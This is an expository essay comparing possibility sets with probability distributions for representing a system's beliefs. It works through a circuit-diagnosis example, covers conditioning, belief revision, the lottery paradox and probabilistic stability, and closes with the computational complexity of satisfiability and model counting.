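# Possibility Sets and Probability Distributions as Ways to Represent Belief: Readability, Computational Cost and Auditing

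## Two ways to write down what a system believes

A reasoning system needs a record of what it takes to be true and what it has yet to settle. The system might be a program that looks for faults in machinery, or a robot with a partial map of a building. Saying that it "believes" something means only that its record implies it. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have mostly worked with two kinds of record. The first lists the situations the system has not ruled out. The second gives every situation a probability, a number for how likely it is.

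The choice matters in practice because a computer has to store the record and answer questions from it in reasonable time, and people may need to inspect it to find out why the system reached some conclusion. Many people think lists are easy to understand but soon become too large to handle, while probabilities stay manageable but are hard to inspect. Whether this is right depends on exactly what each record contains, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work through by hand.

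### A circuit with one wrong output

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, described a program called the General Diagnostic Engine, which finds faults in digital circuits. Their running example has three multipliers (M1, M2, M3) and two adders (A1, A2). With the inputs they chose, each part should behave as follows.

| Component | What it computes | Value if all is well |
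|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| M2 | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| M3 | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

M2 feeds both adders. An engineer measures the two outputs and finds F = 10 and G = 12, so the first output is wrong and the second looks correct.

We assume that the wiring is sound, the readings are accurate, and every component either works or is faulty. A working component always produces the correct output, while a faulty one may produce any output, including the correct one on some inputs. The program has no list of the ways an adder can fail.

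### The possibility set

A possible world is one complete assignment of values to every variable the system considers. This example has five variables, one per component, and each is either "working" or "faulty", so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds. We name a world by listing its faulty components, so {A1, M2} is the world in which only A1 and M2 are faulty, and {} is the world in which every component works.

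The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that a possible world in this sense specifies only the features that matter in the context. Someone who wants to know who will be the next mayor of Vienna doesn't need to distinguish worlds that differ only in whether the mayor is left-handed. Similarly, the circuit's 32 worlds don't specify whether any wires are broken. A designer who worries about a particular wire has to add a variable for it, which doubles the number of worlds.

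The possibility set is the set of possible worlds consistent with everything the system has accepted. The system believes a statement, such as "A1 is faulty", if it is true in every world in the set, and disbelieves it if it is true in none. Otherwise the question is open. When new information arrives, the system removes every world that contradicts it. If S is the old set and E is the set of worlds compatible with the new information, the new set is S ∩ E.

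Stalnaker, in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, dates this approach to belief to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The book used consistent sets of sentences, but Hintikka later put the idea directly in terms of possible worlds. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote a 1969 passage in which he takes any attribution of belief to involve "a division of all possible worlds" into those that fit the attitude and those that do not.

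Before any measurement, the set for the circuit contains all 32 worlds. Suppose F is then measured as 10. If M1 and M2 both worked, X and Y would both be 6, and if A1 also worked, F would be 12. So A1, M1 and M2 cannot all be working. A set of assumptions that cannot all be true given the observations is called a conflict, and {A1, M1, M2} is the first one. It rules out every world in which those three components work, which leaves 28 worlds. Because A2 and M3 can each be working or broken, there are 2 × 2 = 4 worlds to remove: {}, {A2}, {M3} and {A2, M3}.

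The reading G = 12 is the value that a healthy circuit would give, but combined with F = 10 it rules out one more world. If A1 and M1 work, then X = 6 and, since F = 10, Y = 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, then Z = 6 and G = 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working, and {A1, A2, M1, M3} is the second conflict. All four work in only two worlds, {} and {M2}, and the first reading already ruled out {}. The second reading therefore removes only {M2}, the world in which M2 alone is faulty, which leaves 32 − 4 − 1 = 27 worlds.

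At this point, the system believes that at least one of A1, M1 and M2 is faulty, since that holds in all 27 surviving worlds. It has no settled belief about any single component, because each of the five is faulty in some of those worlds and working in others.

The smallest surviving worlds determine the rest, so a reader doesn't need to go through all 27. This works because a faulty component may behave in any way, so adding faults to a surviving world never produces a contradiction. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of faulty components that is consistent with the observations. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal "hitting sets" of the conflicts, where a hitting set has at least one member in common with every conflict.

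With two conflicts the search is short. A1 belongs to both, so {A1} is a diagnosis. M1 also belongs to both, so {M1} is another. If neither of them is faulty, only M2 can account for the first conflict, and the second then needs A2 or M3. That gives {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. These four minimal diagnoses, which de Kleer and Williams call minimal candidates, each correspond to a simple story:

- {A1}: the first adder receives 6 and 6 and puts out 10.
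- {M1}: the first multiplier puts out 4, and A1 correctly adds 4 and 6.
- {A2, M2}: M2 puts out 4, which spoils F, and A2 then turns 4 and 6 into 12.
- {M2, M3}: M2 puts out 4 and M3 puts out 8, so that A2 correctly arrives at 12.

The last two stories require two errors that cancel at G. Most engineers would call that a coincidence and start by checking A1 or M1. The possibility set doesn't justify that choice, because it records which worlds are possible but not how likely each one is.

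### The distribution

A distribution assigns a non-negative weight to each possible world, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the weights of the worlds in which it is true. The support of a distribution is the set of worlds with positive weight.

This record has the longer history. Philosophers have modelled degrees of belief as probabilities since Pascal in the seventeenth century. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the framework now called Bayesian to Thomas Bayes's work of 1763, with the first systematic treatment by Pierre-Simon Laplace, and credits its modern form to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked independently in the 1920s and 1930s. Ramsey and de Finetti tied degrees of belief to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of what goes wrong when the numbers do not add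 up. Someone who is 75% confident of a statement and 30% confident of its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so that person has spent $105 to collect $100. (The argument assumes that confidence shows itself in a willingness to bet, which people who hate betting may reasonably dispute.)

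Updating a distribution goes by the name of conditioning. In the encyclopedia's version it has two steps: set the weight of every excluded world to zero, then multiply the remaining weights by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. This is enough when each world settles whether the evidence occurs. The worlds of the circuit do not. The world {A1} contains a faulty adder, but nothing in it determines whether the adder puts out 10 or 11 or 7. So there is a step in between, in which each surviving weight is multiplied by the probability of the evidence in that world. In one line, with L(w) for the probability of the evidence if w is the actual world:

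new weight of w = old weight of w × L(w) ÷ (sum of old weight × L over all worlds)

Two inputs are still missing. The first is the set of starting weights. Suppose each component is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A world's starting weight is then the product of 0.01 for each faulty component and 0.99 for each working one. The world {A1} gets 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.009606, and {A2, M2} gets 0.01² × 0.99³ = 0.000097, which is 99 times smaller.

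The second input is L. The simplest choice is to assume that the observation is equally likely in every surviving world, so that L is the same for all of them and cancels out. De Kleer and Williams recommend the same shortcut, saying that it makes the computation much simpler and rarely changes how many measurements the program needs.

The arithmetic is then a matter of adding up what the 27 survivors weighed at the start.

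| Faulty components | Worlds at the start | Worlds that survive | Starting weight of each | Total weight of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.950990 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.009606 | 0.019212 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.000097 | 0.000873 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.00000098 | 0.0000098 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 6 | below 0.00000001 | 0.00000005 |
| All | 32 | 27 | | 0.020095 |

Before the measurements, the surviving worlds had about 2% of the total weight. Dividing each of their weights by 0.020095 makes them sum to 1. The worlds {A1} and {M1} each end up with 0.009606 ÷ 0.020095 = 0.478, the same figure that de Kleer and Williams give in the corrected text of 2006. The two double-fault diagnoses each get 0.005.

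There is a quicker way to calculate the probability that A1 is faulty, alone or with others. All 16 worlds in which A1 is faulty survive, and their prior probabilities sum to 0.01, A1's fault rate. Dividing by the total probability of all surviving worlds gives 0.01 ÷ 0.020095 = 0.498. The 16 worlds in which M2 is faulty also had a total prior probability of 0.01. Only one of them was eliminated, but that world, {M2}, in which M2 alone is faulty, accounted for 0.009606 of the total. This leaves 0.000394, so the probability that M2 is faulty is 0.000394 ÷ 0.020095 = 0.0196.

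| Component | Surviving worlds in which it is faulty | Share of the 27 | Probability that it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.498 |
| M1 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.498 |
| M2 | 15 | 0.56 | 0.0196 |
| A2 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.0148 |
| M3 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.0148 |

M2 is faulty in 15 of the surviving worlds, which is more than half, but the probability that it is faulty is about 2%. Each of those worlds has at least two faults, which is rare at these fault rates. The distribution gives a probability of 0.99 that the faulty components include A1 or M1, as the engineer had suspected.

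The small probabilities are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If the fault rate per component is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the probability that A1 is faulty barely changes (0.487), but the probability for M2 rises to 0.17. At a fault rate of 0.5, all worlds have equal weight, so the probability for M2 is 15/27, the share of worlds in which it is faulty. The shortcut about L also matters. De Kleer and Williams give a finer rule, in which a world that makes no prediction about a reading spreads its probability evenly over all the values the reading could take (16 in their example). Under that rule, with the fault rate back at 0.01, the probability for A1 is 0.502, while the probability for M2 drops to 0.0013 because {A1} and {M1} both predict G = 12 and no world with a faulty M2 does. The possibility set contains the same 27 worlds in all these variants.

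A low probability also does not rule a world out. As de Kleer and Williams continue the example, the circuit has two faults that cancel, in A2 and M2, which is the world the distribution has just given 0.005. A further reading, X = 6, temporarily favors the wrong diagnosis even more, raising {A1} to 0.942. {A2, M2} reaches 0.970 only after readings of Y and Z. It could recover because its probability never fell to zero, and it likewise stayed in the possibility set throughout.

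### How the two records relate

If every world starts with nonzero probability, and every surviving world gives the evidence nonzero probability, then the support of the conditioned distribution is exactly the possibility set that elimination leaves. For the circuit, both contain the same 27 worlds. Voorbraak (1999), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, states the general relation in terms of accepted statements, which are those with probability 1. A statement is accepted after conditioning exactly when it follows from the evidence together with the statements accepted before. One can therefore get the set from the distribution by discarding the probabilities. Recovering the distribution from the set requires new information, because the set is compatible with any fault rate strictly between 0 and 1.

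Voorbraak argues that conditioning differs from elimination in more than its use of numbers. When the evidence does not contradict what the system already believes, elimination only adds beliefs and removes none, but conditioning can overturn earlier degrees of belief even when the evidence is entirely compatible with them. For example, M2's probability of being faulty starts at 0.01, rises to 0.337 after the reading F = 10, and falls to 0.0196 after G = 12. In the possibility set, that second reading removed one of 28 worlds.

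At the start, the components fail independently, so five fault rates determine all 32 weights. Conditioning on the two readings makes the faults dependent, which elimination alone does not show. If A1 and M1 were still independent, the probability that both are faulty would be 0.498 × 0.498, or about 0.25. It is actually 0.005, because a fault in either one explains the wrong output and leaves little reason to suspect the other. The five probabilities in the table above are correct, but they no longer determine the distribution.

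### The usual argument

People who compare the two ways of representing belief often conclude that a designer has to give up some understanding of the system to handle large problems. The circuit seems to support their argument, which has four premises.

1. Explicit possibility sets are readable. Anyone can go down the list of 27 worlds and see what the system has ruled out and what it has left open. The property at issue is transparency: how far a person can tell from the representation what the system believes.
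2. Explicit possibility sets grow exponentially. Every additional component doubles the number of worlds at the start, so that a circuit with 50 components has 2⁵⁰ of them, roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵.
3. Probabilities avoid that growth. One fault rate per component was enough to describe the circuit before the measurements, and on the same footing 50 components need 50 numbers.
4. Conclusions drawn from sets are easier to audit. Auditing means establishing which assumptions and evidence a conclusion rests on and whether it follows from them. The conclusion that A1, M1 or M2 is faulty rests on the inputs, one reading and the rules for three components, and a person can check it in a few lines. The figure of 0.0196 for M2 depends in addition on the fault rates, on the assumption of independence, on the shortcut about L, and on a sum over all the surviving worlds.

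## What each representation can and cannot express

The four premises concern how easy each representation is to read, store and check. A designer also needs to know which beliefs each can express, since neither sets nor distributions can express every belief.

### Evidence that falls short of ruling a world out

In *Lowbrow Bayesian Updates*, Lynch (2024) imagines someone who has just woken up without a clock. The possible worlds are morning, around noon, teatime and bedtime. Daylight rules out bedtime. The person then sees people nearby eating tea cookies. If nobody ever eats tea cookies around noon, that rules out noon too. But if a few people do, the observation is compatible with all three remaining worlds, so the possibility set doesn't change.

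Conditioning on the cookies does change the probability distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that the three worlds start at 1/3 each, and the chance of seeing people eat tea cookies is 0.3 in the morning, 0.01 around noon and 0.6 at teatime. The probability of noon then drops from 1/3 to 0.01 ÷ (0.3 + 0.01 + 0.6) ≈ 0.011, but the support still contains all three worlds. Ten independent clues of this kind would bring noon's probability very close to zero without changing the possibility set.

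### Choosing the next measurement

De Kleer and Williams use the weights to decide where an engineer should probe next. After the readings F = 10 and G = 12, the engineer can still measure X, Y or Z. Planning the whole sequence of measurements in advance would take too much computation, so the program looks one step ahead. It scores each option by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

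H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is the average of log(1/p) over the surviving worlds, where p is the probability of each world. H is zero when one world has all the probability and highest when all worlds are equally likely. Finding an item of probability p takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/p), as in a search that halves the field each time, so H is proportional to the average number of steps. For each possible measurement, the program multiplies the entropy after each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the measurement with the lowest total.

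The 27 surviving worlds have an entropy of 0.942, using natural logarithms as the program does. Now consider measuring X:

- X = 6 has probability 0.503. This is what every world with a working M1 predicts. {A1} would then dominate, and the entropy would be 0.279.
- X = 4 has probability 0.493. Five of the eight worlds in which M1 is faulty and A1 works predict it, including {M1}. {M1} would dominate, with an entropy of 0.171.
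- Any other value has probability 0.004, and the entropy would be 0.274. Eleven worlds, all of them improbable, make no prediction about X, and the program spreads their weight evenly over 16 values.

The expected entropy is 0.503 × 0.279 + 0.493 × 0.171 + 0.004 × 0.274 = 0.226. The same calculation gives much higher, and therefore worse, values for Y and Z. The cost in the table is de Kleer and Williams's score, 1 plus the expected change in entropy, so the engineer learns nothing from a measurement with a cost of 1.

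| Measurement | Expected entropy afterwards | Cost | Worlds left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.226 | 0.28 | 22 |
| Y | 0.886 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Z | 0.910 | 0.97 | 26 |

As the last column shows, an engineer with only the possibility set could choose the measurement whose worst outcome leaves the fewest worlds, and would also choose X, though by a small margin. But counting worlds cannot take account of which parts break more often. De Kleer and Williams give the example of a chain of inverters with a wrong output at the end. The best place to measure is the middle of the chain if each inverter has a fault probability of 0.01, but directly after the first inverter if that inverter's fault probability is 0.025, even though the possibility set is the same.

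Probabilities also help an engineer decide when to stop measuring. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis approaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a mistake would be serious. The set gives no comparable signal. In their continuation of the example, where A2 and M2 are faulty, eight worlds remain possible even after the engineer has measured every point, because A1, M1 and M3 could each have a fault that doesn't show on these inputs. But the stopping rule can lead to the wrong repair. After the reading X = 6, the wrong diagnosis {A1} had a probability of 0.942, so an engineer who stopped at 0.9 would have replaced a working adder.

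### Recording ignorance

Distributions do worse when nobody knows how likely the worlds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sophia, who knows little about wine and has to say whether an Austrian Schilcher is red or white. With no reason to favor either, she gives each a probability of 0.5. She also gives 0.5 to heads on a coin she is certain is fair. The probabilities are the same, although she knows the chances for the coin and not for the wine. The possibility set {red, white} records that both colors are possible without specifying their relative likelihood, which a single distribution always does, even when it gives them equal weight.

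Under the principle of indifference, a person without relevant evidence gives every possibility the same probability, but that probability depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a marble's color must be nearly certain that it isn't blue if she spreads her belief evenly over many colors, but must give blue a probability of 0.5 if she considers only "blue" and "not blue". This is a problem for a Bayesian who replies that a uniform distribution over the remaining worlds would do everything the set does.

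The circuit has the same problem. If all 27 worlds are equally likely, the probability that exactly one component is faulty is 2/27, or 0.07. If each number of faulty components from one to five is equally likely, that probability is 0.20. Neither reading of the circuit is a reason to prefer one division over the other. Lynch raises the issue for times of day, which one could weight equally or by duration. The principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution compatible with what is known, extends indifference to cases of partial knowledge. But entropy depends on how the possibilities are divided, so one still has to choose a division.

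A better reply is to add a variable. If the worlds also specify a coin's bias, a person who knows that the coin is fair puts all the weight on a bias of 0.5, while someone who knows nothing spreads it out. The two people then react differently to ten heads in a row, as they should. This does separate ignorance from known chances, but the spread over biases needs weights too, and nobody has told the second person what they are. (Using a set of distributions, which a later section discusses, avoids having to pick one.)

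### False observations

So far every reading has been correct. Suppose instead that A2 and M2 are faulty and X is really 6, but the engineer misreads it as 4. Elimination removes every world in which M1 works, including the true one. M1 is faulty in all sixteen remaining worlds, and nothing about the set shows the error. Later readings can't restore the true world, because in de Kleer and Williams's scheme an eliminated candidate never reappears.

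Conditioning makes the same mistake if the model gives misreadings a probability of zero. If the model instead allows one reading in 1,000 to be wrong, with every wrong value equally likely, the true world keeps a very small weight. A second reading that correctly gives 6 cancels the misreading, and a third reading of 6 gives the worlds that predict 6 far more weight than the rest.

A designer could give the set the same protection by adding a variable for whether each reading is accurate. But then every combination of faults appears in some world where the readings are wrong, so the readings rule none out. To learn anything, the designer has to assume a limit on the number of wrong readings, perhaps one, and that assumption may also be false.

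Sometimes observers know that they are unsure of what they saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a version of conditioning for this case, which takes an average over the possible observations A₁, A₂ and so on, using the observer's new confidence pᵢ in each:

new P(B) = Σ P(B | Aᵢ) × pᵢ

Suppose the light is poor, and the engineer is 90% sure the meter shows 6 and 10% sure it shows 4. With the shortcut about L, the probability that A1 is faulty is 0.981 if X = 6 and 0.010 if X = 4, so the new probability is 0.9 × 0.981 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.884. With a plain possibility set, the engineer must either accept that X = 6 or leave the reading out.

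Contradictory readings cause a different failure. If the engineer measures F again and gets 11, no world is compatible with both readings, because we assumed that readings are accurate and the program treats values as constant. The possibility set is then empty. Every statement is trivially true in all members of an empty set, so by our definition the system believes both that A1 works and that A1 is faulty. The distribution also fails, because the remaining weights add up to zero and rescaling them would mean dividing by zero. Both failures are easier to notice than the misreading of X.

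Conditioning therefore cannot restore a possibility that either a possibility set or a probability distribution has ruled out. According to the encyclopedia, a statement with probability 1 keeps that probability through all later conditioning. A system can revise a belief only if it gives the alternative some weight from the start.

### Falling back to the next most plausible worlds

One can also repair the set without probabilities. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed the standard theory of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them. Logic alone doesn't determine which old beliefs to give up, so the theory needs additional information. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* describes a version in which a preference ordering over worlds supplies it. The new beliefs are whatever holds in the most preferred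 worlds consistent with the observation.

Suppose we prefer worlds with fewer faults. The system then believes only what holds in the top-ranked survivors and keeps the others in reserve.

| Latest reading | Most plausible surviving worlds |
|---|---|
| None | {} |
| F = 10 | {A1}, {M1}, {M2} |
| G = 12 | {A1}, {M1} |
| X = 6 | {A1} |
| Y = 4 | {A2, M2}, {M2, M3} |
| Z = 6 | {A2, M2} |

After the reading of X, the system wrongly believes A1 is the only faulty component, but it corrects this belief as soon as the reading of Y contradicts it. The ordering is enough to do this without probabilities.

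The recovery also depends on a rule for updating the ordering, which the 1985 theory doesn't supply. That theory takes a set of beliefs and an ordering as input but returns only a new set of beliefs, so there is no ordering to determine how beliefs should change after the next surprise. The table assumes that we keep ranking worlds by their number of faults. Friedman and Halpern propose a general rule for updating plausibility orderings, modeled on conditioning, which leaves the relative probabilities of everything compatible with the evidence unchanged.

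### When the truth was never among the worlds

Suppose all five components work, but a damaged wire between M1 and A1 delivers 4 to A1 instead of 6. The engineer measures X = 6 at M1 and Y = 6 at M2, and F is still 10. A1 is now faulty in every world in the possibility set, and the distribution gives a probability of 1 that A1 is faulty. The engineer replaces A1, gets the same readings, and has to conclude that the new adder is faulty too.

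Neither record has a world for the damaged wire, so neither elimination nor reweighting can find it. A preference ordering doesn't help, since the system can only fall back to worlds in the ordering. The distribution does contain a hint, because the worlds compatible with the first two readings started with only 2% of the weight, and a figure that low can mean the model is missing something. But an ordinary fault in a reliable component produces an equally low figure, so the engineer can't tell from the figure which has happened.

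### From probabilities to beliefs

A designer who wants the benefits of both records could keep a distribution and derive a possibility set from it. Using the distribution's support is safe but not very informative, because it includes even the world in which all five components are faulty. Another option is to believe whatever has a high enough probability, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis. The 0.9 stopping rule is an example.

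The philosopher Henry Kyburg found the standard problem with this idea, the lottery paradox, in 1961. It needs four assumptions:

- A rational person believes a statement exactly when its probability reaches some threshold, such as 0.99.
- A fair lottery has 100 tickets, and exactly one of them wins.
- A rational person who believes several statements also believes that they are all true together.
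- A rational person's beliefs don't contradict each other.

Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the person believes of every ticket that it will lose. The person therefore believes that all the tickets will lose, while also believing that one will win.

The lottery itself is hard to object to, and raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because a lottery with 1,000 tickets produces the same contradiction. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids the contradiction but creates other problems. The encyclopedia, citing Roorda, reports that under this threshold anyone who believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president should be willing to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar, and could never give up the belief through conditioning.

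Kyburg rejected the assumption about combining beliefs, and the circuit shows why someone might. With a threshold of 0.97, the system believes that M2 works (0.980), that A2 works (0.985) and that M3 works (0.985), but the probability that all three work is only 0.961. It can be reasonable to accept each small risk but not the total. However, such beliefs no longer correspond to a possibility set, because statements that are each true in every world of a set are always true together. Allowing contradictory beliefs is no better, because the matching possibility set is empty.

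Several philosophers have tried to modify the threshold by adding an exception for cases like lotteries, where a group of statements are each very likely but undermine one another. Korb showed in 1992 that exceptions of this kind exclude far too much. If A is any statement that is likely but not certain, then the statements "A is false or ticket 1 loses", "A is false or ticket 2 loses", and so on are each very likely. Together with A, they imply that every ticket loses, so the exception forbids believing A.

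Lara Buchak argues that no rule based only on probabilities can determine what it is reasonable to believe. For example, if a bus hits a parked car, it can be reasonable to believe the bus was blue when a 90% reliable witness says so, but not when the only evidence is that 90% of local buses are blue, even though the probability is the same.

### Beliefs that stay probable

Hannes Leitgeb's proposal keeps a numerical rule but requires more than a high probability. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) defines a set of worlds as stable for a threshold t (at least 1/2) if its probability stays above t after conditioning on any evidence that has positive probability and is compatible with at least one world in the set. The system believes the smallest stable set and everything that follows from it. If the number of worlds is finite, a smallest stable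 set always exists.

The hardest test for a set is evidence that leaves only its least likely world and all the worlds outside it. With t = 1/2, the set passes if that one world outweighs everything outside put together. In the circuit, {A1} and {M1} have 0.478 each and the other 25 worlds have 0.044 between them, so the two together are stable. The system believes that exactly one component is faulty and that it is A1 or M1. This is a proper possibility set, so its beliefs are consistent and combine without trouble. (They can still be false, as they are if A2 and M2 are the faulty parts.)

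The rule also avoids the lottery paradox. If Sophia learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her probability that ticket 1 will lose would drop to 1/2, which is not above the threshold. The same applies to every other ticket, so under this rule she doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

However, the rule can forbid beliefs that seem reasonable. The encyclopedia gives an example from Kelly and Lin in which a doctor thinks that a patient will survive exactly n months with probability 1/2ⁿ, which makes it more than 99.9% likely that he will die within a year. Under the stability requirement, she can't believe that he will die within a year, or anything else of interest about how long he has left. If she becomes very slightly more pessimistic about the first month, she can believe that he will be dead within two months.

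The circuit is just as sensitive. If we raise the fault rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the smallest stable set grows from 2 worlds to 21. The probability that A1 or M1 is faulty is still 0.925, but the system no longer believes that either is faulty. Belief again depends on how the worlds are divided up. If Sophia distinguishes only between "ticket 1 wins" and "some other ticket wins", she may believe that ticket 1 will lose after all.

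Ideally, revising the beliefs extracted from a distribution would give the same result as conditioning the distribution first and then extracting the beliefs. Kelly and Lin proved that, under plausible assumptions, no revision method that follows the 1985 theory can do this. Mierzewski therefore takes conditioning and the stability rule as given and works out how the resulting beliefs change.

The system never drops a belief on learning something compatible with all its beliefs, but it can fail to reason by cases. In Mierzewski's example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with 4 red, 3 green and 3 blue balls, and the threshold t is 1/2. If the system learns that the ball is green, it believes that the ball isn't blue. If it learns that the ball isn't green, it believes that the ball is red (probability 4/7), and therefore that it isn't blue. Yet before learning either, it doesn't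 believe that the ball isn't blue. The probability of "red or green" is 0.7, but it would fall to exactly 1/2, which is not above t, if the system learned that the ball wasn't red.

Mierzewski's main result is a representation theorem about tables that list, for every possible piece of evidence, the strongest thing the system would believe after learning it. The theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a table to come from some distribution under the stability rule. No plausibility ordering of the worlds can replace the distribution, and Mierzewski acknowledges that his conditions can be seen as implicitly encoding some of the probabilities. So a system that extracts stable beliefs can't discard the distribution and keep only the set. To update correctly without the distribution, it would need the whole table, which has 2³² − 1 rows (about 4.3 billion) for the circuit's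 32 worlds.

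## How the number of possibilities grows and what each question costs

A table with 4.3 billion rows for a circuit of five components is an extreme case of combinatorial explosion. People use the term for three different computational demands: storing a belief, updating it when evidence arrives, and answering a question from it. A designer can often reduce one of these demands, but doing so usually increases another.

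With n yes/no variables there are 2ⁿ worlds. Written out in full, a possibility set takes 2ⁿ entries, each marking a world as "in" or "out". A distribution with no particular structure takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, because the last weight is whatever brings the total to 1. The storage needed for either full record therefore grows exponentially with n.

The usual argument hides this by comparing a set written out in full with a distribution written compactly, as one fault rate per component. But sets have short descriptions too. The two conflicts {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3} are enough to pick out all 27 surviving worlds. (A later section covers compact encodings of both kinds.)

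Updating a compact record can take almost no computation. When a reading arrives, a program that stores constraints just adds one to its list. A program that stores a distribution can do the same by keeping the five fault rates and adding the reading to a list of evidence. Both programs then have to do all the arithmetic when somebody asks a question.

### Possible, certain and probable

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some program solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes/no problems that are easy in this sense. Going through 2ⁿ worlds one by one takes too many steps to meet this standard, because 2ⁿ grows faster than any fixed power of n.

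The question "Is it possible that M2 is faulty?" belongs to the class NP, in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly. Here the certificate is a single world in which M2 is faulty, such as {A2, M2}, which is possible because it contains a member of each conflict. The general problem of deciding whether at least one possible world meets a set of constraints is called satisfiability. It is NP-complete, which means that an easy method for solving it would make every problem in NP easy. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most researchers doubt that there is one.

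The question "Is it certain that A1 or M1 is faulty?" belongs to coNP, in which every "no" has a certificate. {A2, M2} is again a certificate here, since A1 and M1 both work in it. A "yes" is harder to prove, because the claim must hold in every surviving world. Some claims have a short proof, such as the first conflict, which shows that A1, M1 or M2 must be faulty. But no known kind of proof is short for every true statement of this sort.

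"How probable is it that M2 is faulty?" is a counting question. If all worlds had the same weight, the program would need two counts, and the answer would be 15 ÷ 27. With unequal weights, it needs two sums of weights instead. *Complexity of counting* (Arora and Barak, 2006) defines the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") as the functions that count certificates, and proves that model counting is #P-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class.

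A program that can count can also answer the other two questions. A statement is possible if the number of surviving worlds where it holds is at least one, and certain if that number equals the total number of surviving worlds. The reverse may not work. Arora and Barak note that nobody knows whether an easy method for satisfiability would make counting easy. A theorem Toda proved in 1989 suggests that counting is much harder. It implies that an easy method for counting would also solve problems that seem to lie beyond NP, such as whether someone can set half of a circuit's inputs so that its output is 1 whatever values the other half take.

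Counting doesn't have to mean visiting every world. For the circuit, a program can branch on one component at a time:

- If A1 is faulty, the other four components can be in any state, because A1 belongs to both conflicts. That gives 16 worlds.
- If A1 works and M1 is faulty, the other three can be in any state, which gives 8 worlds.
- If A1 and M1 both work, M2 must be faulty (1 way) and so must at least one of A2 and M3 (3 ways), which gives 1 × 3 = 3 worlds.

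The counts for the three cases add up to 27. Replacing them with fault rates gives 0.01 + 0.0099 + 0.000195 = 0.020095, the total weight of the survivors.

*Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (Bartal, Fried and Lagniez, 2026) describes two techniques that current programs for exact counting mostly rely on. The programs split a problem into parts that share no variables and multiply the counts, as in the last case above, and they store each part's count for reuse. But most of them discard these results between runs, so a planner who changes a handful of roads has to recount the whole network, and the compact record has only postponed the work of updating.

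Bartal and colleagues built a counter that keeps its stored counts between runs, and they report that reusing them can make it faster by orders of magnitude. However, a stored count can be wrong once a constraint is added. For example, the constraint "x or y" allows three worlds, and adding "not both" leaves two. Some counters save memory by leaving two-variable constraints out of the description under which they store a count. If they kept their counts between runs, they would look up 3 when the right answer is now 2. When a constraint is added to a satisfiability program, anything it has already shown to be impossible stays impossible, because the new constraint can only remove worlds.

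### Easy to find, hard to count

Suppose every conflict in a larger circuit contains exactly two components. Finding a surviving world is then trivial, because the world in which every component is faulty always survives. But counting the surviving worlds is #P-complete, as Valiant (1979) showed in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*.

Each conflict here is a clause of the form "a is faulty or b is faulty". More generally, a two-literal clause joins two statements with "or", and either statement may be negated, as in "a is faulty or b works". Satisfiability is still easy to check for any collection of such clauses. If one half of a clause is false, the other half must be true, so a program can follow the forced steps from each variable and check for a contradiction. This procedure finds one world but doesn't show how many others there are.

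Some instances are easy to count. If the conflicts form a chain, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on, the program can add one component at a time. When the last component is faulty, the ones before it can be in any arrangement allowed for a chain one component shorter. When the last component works, the one before it must be faulty, and the rest can be in any arrangement allowed for a chain two components shorter. So each count is the sum of the previous two, and chains of one to five components have 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 allowed arrangements. The general problem is hard because the conflicts may form a tangled network with no convenient end to start from.

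For parity constraints, it is easy both to find a world that satisfies them and to count all such worlds. A parity constraint specifies whether an even or an odd number of certain variables are true, as a checksum does. Such constraints are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so a program can solve them by elimination, as with ordinary linear equations. If there are n variables and r independent equations, and the equations don't contradict each other, 2ⁿ⁻ʳ worlds remain. The program can therefore calculate the count without examining individual worlds. With 50 variables and 20 independent equations, the count is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

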